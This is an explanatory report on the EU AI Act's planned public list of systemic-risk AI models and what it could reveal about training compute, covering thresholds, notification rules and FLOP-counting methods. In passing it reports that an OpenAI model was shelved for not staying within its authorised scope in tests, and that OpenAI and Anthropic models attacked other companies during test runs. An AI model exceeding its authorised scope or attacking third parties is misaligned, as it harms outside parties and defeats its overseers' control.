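# The EU list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk as a source of data on training compute

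## What the EU list is and why compute researchers want it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, while Chapter V covers the large models that such applications run on. Chapter V places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. Article 52(6) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to publish a list of those models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no official list.

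The list interests people who study the pace of AI progress because models qualify for it mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. When a model's training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must tell the Commission. With some exceptions, an entry would therefore be official confirmation that a named developer had trained a model using more than that amount of computation.

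### Training compute

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training a model means repeatedly showing it data and adjusting its parameters, the numeric values that make up the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The AI Act refers instead to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and deciding what to count in that total is harder than it looks.

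A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which describes a chip and not a model. The two are related by a short formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips for a little over five weeks. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, and at 40 per cent of peak the same 10,000 chips would need about thirteen weeks. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer chips do the work in fewer chip-weeks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the spring of 2025, estimates the cost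 of a run of this size at tens of millions of euros. The Commission took that figure from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from outside the companies.

Researchers track training compute because of scaling laws. These are experimentally observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data. More compute goes with lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with greater ability. Compute is also roughly proportional to what a developer pays for hardware time, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Few other single numbers are related to both a model's ability and the spending on it.

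Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities and risks. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Work on a model after its main training run can also improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Hooker, with whom Heim and Koessler disagree, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that legal thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. That criticism matters mainly to regulators, who want to know which models are dangerous. It matters less to researchers studying how fast developers are scaling up their inputs, because compute is what they want to measure, but it also applies to them when they use compute to infer abilities.

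### What researchers would like to know

Compute researchers first want to know the size of the largest training runs, which shows where the frontier is, and then how fast that size is growing. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months. At that pace, the largest run grows tenfold in about twenty months and 64-fold in three years. Newer data are needed to tell whether the pace has held since their paper.

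Those observations need dates, because researchers can't plot training compute over time without them. They also want to know how many developers have reached a given scale and how long the others took to follow the first. A legal list may help most with this question, because outsiders can often guess that the best-known companies have passed 10^25 FLOP but have much less evidence about lesser-known developers.

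Developers used to publish some of this information themselves. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's training compute as about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold. OpenAI withheld the figure from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Two documents from one company do not establish a trend, but they illustrate what has gone missing and why researchers now depend so much on estimates. The question is whether a legal duty to report can make usable data public again.

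A law can require companies to report their models without making the reports public. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, companies in the United States were to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the government, but the order provided for no public register. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the EU, the same article that requires companies to report to the Commission also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models.

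### The Act's two classes of model

Models with systemic risk belong to the wider class of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. This definition sets no compute threshold, but the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 (the Guidelines) do. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises the criteria as more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language. GPT-3 would qualify. Providers, the companies or bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

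The narrower class is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, or to models with equivalent impact. The Commission's examples include a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and loss of control over a model that acts autonomously. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

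Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria that include its number of users and its access to tools. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

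The second route makes it harder to infer compute from the list, because a model could appear there after a training run well below 10^25 FLOP. The presumption is also open to rebuttal, so a model above the threshold could in principle stay off. Membership of the class is good evidence about compute, but a researcher would want to know by which route each model had entered. Article 52(6) requires a list of models, but it does not require the Commission to state each model's route or training compute.

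The threshold has also stayed the same while the number of models expected to pass it has grown. In its answers of spring 2025, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary tool by which providers can show compliance, assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website devoted to the Act, they explained this assumption and warned that 10^25 FLOP might have been a suitable threshold when the Act passed but would soon stop being one. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.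 The two figures do not give a growth rate, because the experts counted providers and Bertuzzi counted models, and one company can easily account for several models.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission says the threshold is under review. If it stayed at 10^25 FLOP, the list would gain more entries each year and give researchers a consistent record of who reaches that scale, but it would become less informative about the largest training runs. Raising the threshold would restrict the list to frontier models again, but would break the continuity of the data.

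### The timetable

Three dates in August govern what the Commission can know and when.

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in its amended form. Providers' duty to notify the Commission and the Commission's duty to publish a list are both in that chapter, so both took effect that day. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first edition.

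The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which receives notifications and supervises general-purpose AI models, can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order risk mitigation and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. In the year before, a provider that failed to notify was already breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The Commission writes that during that year the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

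The third date is 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, under Article 111 as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but it did not change this date or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

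The 2027 date matters to researchers because the handful of models that had already passed 10^25 FLOP when the Act became law have the longest grace period, and any time series about that threshold starts with them. A list published before August 2027 could therefore be legally complete and still lack its earliest data points. Article 111 also does not address models that providers retire before the deadline, so some of the oldest may never appear.

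### Four dates for each model

Every model that reaches the list would have four dates of its own, and confusing them would produce wrong conclusions about speed.

| Date | What happens | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing date | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The provider |
| Notification date | The provider tells the Commission | The provider and the Commission |
| Release date | The model first goes on the EU market | Usually everyone |
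| Listing date | The model appears on the list | Everyone, once there is a list |

They need not fall in this order. A provider must notify within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. Companies allocate compute before a run begins, so the notification can come before the crossing. The release date is when the model first becomes available in the EU, which may be later than its launch elsewhere. It can also be earlier than any launch under the model's own name, because a provider that builds a model into its own product has generally placed it on the market.

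Suppose that two successive record runs differ in size by a factor of four and their crossing dates are twelve months apart, so the growth rate is fourfold a year. If the second model waited three months longer than the first to be listed, a researcher who sees only the listing dates will calculate a gap of fifteen months and a growth rate of about threefold a year. A delay that was the same for every model would cancel out, but delays probably vary, because the administrative procedure leaves room for argument and confidentiality claims.

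The provider trains the model, counts the compute under the Commission's rules and notifies the AI Office. The Commission then decides whether the model belongs in the class and what to publish about it. Outsiders can infer something about scale or timing from the entry only after that. Article 52 sets out the steps up to the Commission's decision in some detail.

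## From a planned training run to a listed model

Most models would enter the systemic-risk class through the compute presumption in Article 51, without a Commission decision. Under Article 52, the provider must report such a model and may argue for an exception. The Commission has to decide only when a provider argues for an exception or fails to report a model, or when officials want to add a model below the compute threshold.

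### What sets off the duty to notify

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission is supposed to specify how to measure this in delegated acts, which are secondary rules that the Act empowers it to adopt. Until it does, training compute is nearly the only criterion. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only two things trigger the duty to notify: training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a provider matched the best models on every benchmark with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the Commission would not currently expect a notification, and the model could enter the class only if the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

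Article 52(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, starts the two-week period for notification when the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition means the period can start much earlier. Recital 112, an explanatory passage that helps interpret the law but is not itself a rule, explains that training a general-purpose model takes planning and an "upfront allocation of compute resources" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), so a provider can know before training is complete that the model will pass the threshold.

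The European Commission goes further in the Guidelines. Providers plan and allocate compute before the large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general capabilities, so they should estimate the total before that run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks of making it. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking compute during training and for as long as the model exists, because later training by the same provider counts toward the model's total and could take it past the threshold after release.

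The notification must give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider calculated it. If the run has not begun, the figure is a forecast, and Article 52 does not require the provider to send a corrected figure when the run ends.

### Why the crossing date is nearly the start date

Suppose a provider plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days at a constant rate. The run uses about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 FLOP after 1.8 days, with 98 per cent of the training still to come. For any run at a constant rate:

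crossing time = length of run × 10^25 ÷ total training compute

| Total training compute of a 90-day run | Days until it passes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 60 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 18 |
| 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 |

Developers don't train at a constant rate, since they may add chips along the way or lose time to faults. In the extreme case where the rate rose steadily from zero over the whole 90 days, cumulative compute would grow with the square of time, and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would still pass the threshold after about 13 days, a seventh of the way through. For the largest runs, the crossing date is therefore close to the start date and a poor guide to when the developer finished the model.

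Notification can be due before training begins. Suppose a provider settles its compute budget on 1 March for a run that will use fifty times the threshold, starts the run on 1 April and releases the model on 1 October. Under the Guidelines, the notification is due by 15 March, 17 days before the run starts and 200 days before release. If the provider counted the two weeks from the day the run crossed the threshold, it would notify by 16 April. It could try to defend the later date, because the Guidelines do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But it would have to explain how it committed the chips for such a large run without knowing that the model would pass the threshold.

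With smaller runs, a provider can more easily be unsure whether it will have to notify. If it plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then decides to train for longer, it may not find out until late in the run.

Notification dates from the summer of 2025 would also be misleading. Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission expected every provider that had already trained, was training or was planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release to notify within two weeks. A provider whose run had ended in May had the same deadline, 16 August, as one whose run would start in September, so any cluster of notifications in those two weeks would carry almost no information about the pace of training.

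### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider may attach to its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add other information relevant to capabilities, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools. Arguing for an exception therefore means giving the AI Office a fuller technical description than an ordinary notification requires, including many of the details developers most want to keep secret.

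To succeed, the provider has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers that a model with mitigated risks still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing. The useful argument is therefore that the model is not among the most advanced.

That argument should become easier to make for models just above the threshold. The Commission judges high-impact capabilities by comparing the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it takes into account how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider notifying a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when leading runs are fifty times larger has a reasonable case, whereas the provider of a leading model has almost none. If the threshold stays the same, the models missing from an otherwise complete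 list would mostly be ones just above it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) rejects the comparison on which this argument rests. It argues that many kinds of model can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination, so it is unclear why a risk should count as systemic only when it is specific to the most advanced. The objection concerns how well the Act protects people. For someone tracking the most advanced models, a definition tied to them is convenient, provided that the Commission applies it consistently.

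Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. Its final decision must give reasons. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, because submitting arguments doesn't suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class on the day the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

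Article 52 sets no time limit for the Commission's answer. A contested model stays in the class while the Commission considers the arguments, but the Act does not specify when to list it. The Commission could reasonably list it at once and remove it later if the challenge succeeds, or wait until the dispute is over.

### Designation, and who belongs on the list

If a provider fails to report a model that meets the condition, the Commission may designate the model when it learns of it, and may fine the provider. The Commission can also use the second route into the class, whatever the model's training compute, by following the procedure in Article 52(4).

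The Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a model under Article 52(4). Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act* reproduces, gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Researchers cannot infer a model's training compute from any of these examples.

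A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment at least six months after the decision. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and whose provider raised no objection with the notification. Such a model could remain in the class long after other models had overtaken it.

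| How a model enters the class | Training compute | When the provider's duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies and does not object, or the Commission rejects its objections | Above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition |
| Another company makes a large modification to a model with systemic risk | The modification itself may use less than 10^25 FLOP | When the modified model meets the condition |
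| The Commission designates a model that its provider failed to report | Above 10^25 FLOP | When the model met the condition |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | Any amount | When the Commission informs the provider |

Article 52(6) calls for a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and does not limit it to designated models, so all four kinds belong on it. People sometimes call any model above the threshold "designated" under the AI Act, which can mislead. Searches whose newest results dated from early November 2026 found no credible report of a designation, but the Commission could publish a list without one. One valid notification whose provider raised no objection would be enough for an entry.

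### Models that are not on the EU market

A provider with a model on the EU market may be based anywhere. Chinese companies were among those that received requests for information from the AI Office in August 2026, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A model is placed on the EU market when it is first supplied there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This includes offering access through an API or uploading the model to a public repository for download in the EU.

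A developer that sells its model only outside the EU has no duty to notify, so a list limited to the EU market would miss its training run, however large. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats the original developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider, and the model could then be listed under a company that did not train it.

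Restricted releases also count as placing a model on the market. The Guidelines set no minimum number of customers, and one of their examples is copying a model onto a single customer's own infrastructure. A model sold to only a few companies is therefore on the EU market, provided those companies are European. It is less clear whether giving outside testers access counts, because this may not be a supply in the course of a commercial activity, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

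Internal use can also bring a model into scope. Under the Guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Article 2(6) exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reads this exemption narrowly, as arguably covering only models that a provider has trained and deployed internally solely for research. The exemption might apply to a model that a company kept for its own laboratory, but it would be much harder to claim if the model also wrote software that customers depended on.

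### Unreleased models

These exemptions fit awkwardly with the early deadline for notification. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market. On a strict reading, nobody is the provider of a general-purpose AI model while the training run is still being planned, so nobody has to notify. Recital 112 supports the opposite reading, since it describes early notification as a way for the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of these models. It adds that this matters especially for open-source models, because the provider may find it harder to take the necessary safety measures after release.

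The Commission appears to resolve the conflict by looking at the developer's intentions. It writes in its *General FAQ* that providers must notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", and the Guidelines refer to models that a provider is training "with a view to" placing them on the market. A developer that plans a European release would therefore have to notify before training, while one that plans a pure research model would not. These plans can change in the months between training and release.

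OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shelving the October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model's training compute very likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP, since it was a successor to the company's flagship model. If it did, and if OpenAI had meant to release the model in the EU and had trained it in a new pre-training run, then on the Commission's reading OpenAI had to notify the Commission before that run began. Shelving the model afterwards would not undo the notification, and Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing one.

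If OpenAI instead made GPT-6.1 Astra by training the earlier GPT-6 Astra further, it may have had nothing new to notify. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as further development of the same model, so a new version number does not make a new model. One notification could therefore cover several products, and a researcher who expected one entry per product name would miscount.

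Whether a shelved model belongs on the list depends on how OpenAI used it. If OpenAI used it only for research, it would fall within the exclusion for models not yet on the market, and the Commission would have good grounds to leave it off. If OpenAI used it in the processes behind its commercial services, it would arguably be on the market already and belong on the list. Most likely, the Commission would know about the model but the public list would omit it. Notifications are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

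The Commission takes an interest in what models do before release. In October 2026 it was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had attacked other companies during test runs, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This is weak evidence about the notification duty, because providers of released models also have safety duties and must report serious incidents. Arab 48 reported that Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said the Act's rules cover the whole life cycle of models. That fits a broad reading of the notification duty but does not settle when it begins.

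### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission regards a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

A company that trains an existing model further becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, a company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to further train a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider, because the bar is 1 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders often don't know the original figure. If the company cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the bar for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

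For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the ordinary bar would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times this substitute. As developers disclose less about their training compute, more small modifications could qualify. A modifying company must also report the compute that triggered its duty, which might be 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold associated with the list. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would qualify for now and that the rule was mainly meant for the future.

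### Could the Commission designate a model far below the threshold?

In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek was a prominent example of why the Commission might want to designate models on the basis of capabilities. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute", and that the AI Office could make such designations.

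ESM3 is a family of models that predict and design proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and argues that the Commission could and should change this by designating the model.

Qureshi and colleagues begin their argument with the danger ESM3 could pose. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including the design and weaponisation of a pathogen. They describe these ratings as subjective and did not test them by experiment. They also cite researchers who think that current biological models are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

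The first question is whether ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model, because the Commission can designate only those. The Guidelines say that such a model should be able to generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions. Qureshi and colleagues reply that recital 98 describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as showing significant generality. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. They also point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind.

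Whether ESM3 counts as general-purpose depends largely on whether a model can be general within a single science. ESM3 performs many different tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Guidelines exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, even when their training compute is high. But the European Commission allows that a model may "exceptionally" be general-purpose without meeting the language criterion. The Commission could therefore designate ESM3 without new legislation, though this would stretch its own guidance. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer that it also revise the Guidelines.

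The paper's compute figure also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to ESM3's smallest version, which they say was trained on 771 billion tokens, the small units into which developers divide training data. A common approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for this version's 1.4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the stated figure. For the 98 billion parameters of the largest version, it gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would match the stated figure if the developers had passed over the data a little more than twice. The figure very probably belongs to the largest version. If so, the small version, which anyone can download, falls below the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models as well as failing the language test, and the case for designating it is weaker than the paper suggests.

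The largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission designated ESM3, the list would include a model that was there for reasons unrelated to the scale of frontier training.

There is little sign that designations of this kind are close. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February 2026, citing an internal Commission document, that the Commission had given low priority to several implementing rules, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. This delays more detailed criteria, but the Commission can still designate models under Annex XIII as it stands, a power it has had since 2 August 2025. However, since it has put off refining its criteria, the Commission seems unlikely to begin with a disputed protein model. For now, almost every entry will probably come from the compute presumption.

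### The review of the threshold

The same internal document lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson had already told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that large numbers of models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP and that the threshold should be adjusted over time. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law from the European Parliament and the governments of the member states.

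The review had apparently not changed the threshold by 4 December 2026. Searches up to that date found no delegated act amending it, and the text of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10^25 FLOP.

The legislators also did not change the procedure in Article 52 when they amended the Act in 2026. The Parliament voted for the Digital Omnibus on 16 June (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and the Omnibus became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the Omnibus changes, and none are in Article 52. Article 51 also kept its two conditions and its threshold. Providers planning a run in late 2026 therefore faced the same threshold as in 2024, and a provider close to it had to work out which of its computations counted towards the total.

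## How training compute is counted against the threshold

The Act gives little detail on how to count cumulative training compute. According to Recital 111, the total covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission set out the working rules in an annex to its Guidelines, issued on 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, which may be a misprint or the date of a newer version.

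According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, a pool of outside experts advised the Commission, and their studies informed the Guidelines. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) wrote the study on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. The study does not state the Commission's position, and the Commission departed from the researchers' advice on several points.

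### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. That includes the large pre-training run and fine-tuning (further training on smaller, more specialised datasets). It also includes generating synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider keeps the best ten, the provider must count the compute for all 100. A provider that builds a model from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) must also count the compute used to produce them.

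Providers may leave out compute that did not itself improve the model, such as evaluations, safety tests and failed experiments in generating data. They may also leave out research that helped only by teaching their staff something, such as a more efficient training technique. The Commission does not require them to count the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from, or auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during fine-tuning. Providers may also exclude the compute spent recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a calculation, to save memory.

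The legal total is smaller than the compute a developer uses to create a model, because exploratory runs, which can be large, do not count. For the 10^23 FLOP criterion that defines general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts towards the systemic-risk threshold but not towards this lower one.

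### Counting by hardware

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the annex describes two. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and its utilisation.

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 35 per cent of it on average:

10,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

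If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to determine. It has to mean the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, not the share of time they are busy, because a busy chip may still be waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step in the calculation. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models. Over that range, the same 10,000 chips would perform between 1.0 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. The provider can measure its own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to assume a figure.

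A chip can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its peak speed depends on the precision used. The European Commission counts operations equally at any precision. A provider that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and keeps the same utilisation will therefore reach the threshold in half the time, and one that uses the wrong peak speed in the formula will miscalculate its compute by a factor of two.

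### Counting by architecture

The second method works from the model and its data. For a large transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. If the provider trains on the same data several times, it counts the tokens each time.

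Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts. Erben and colleagues included it in a more detailed calculation and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent more than the formula gives. They also report that Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for large models.

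Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26. The annex doesn't mention mixture-of-experts models and offers the short formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. But its more general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations performed in each, and a chip performs no operations for inactive parameters, so this formula should give the same result as counting only the active ones.

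The two methods can give very different results when one of the inputs is a guess. The European Commission estimates in the annex that an unnamed language model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either the real utilisation was much lower or the chips did other work during those hours.

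### The error margin

The provider must estimate training compute to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, in its own best judgement, and document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The two significant figures in a notification can therefore suggest more precision than is required. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. Two providers with identical training runs could properly report figures that differ by a factor of almost 1.9, equivalent to more than five months of growth at fourfold a year.

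Near the threshold, the 30 per cent margin affects whether a provider notifies at all. The margin includes the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With 5,000 chips instead of 10,000, the run in the earlier example comes to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, with a margin from 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The same run would pass 10^25 if the chips achieved 39 per cent of peak speed instead of 35. Under the Guidelines, a provider may have to notify early if passing the threshold is "reasonably likely", a phrase they do not define.

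The choice of method can determine whether a provider has to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and architecture methods on models whose developers had published enough information and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). If the hardware method gave 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture method 9.3 × 10^24, the mean would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider would have to notify. The Commission did not adopt this rule, so a provider that believes the architecture method is more accurate for its model can rely on the lower figure and not notify.

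### Where careful counts diverge

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The compute for updating the parameters clearly counts. The attempts are in effect private synthetic data, so the compute for generating them should count too, even for attempts that the provider discards.

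Erben and colleagues reach the same result by a different rule. They count the compute used to generate training data that depend on the model's current state, because another model could not easily reuse such data. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

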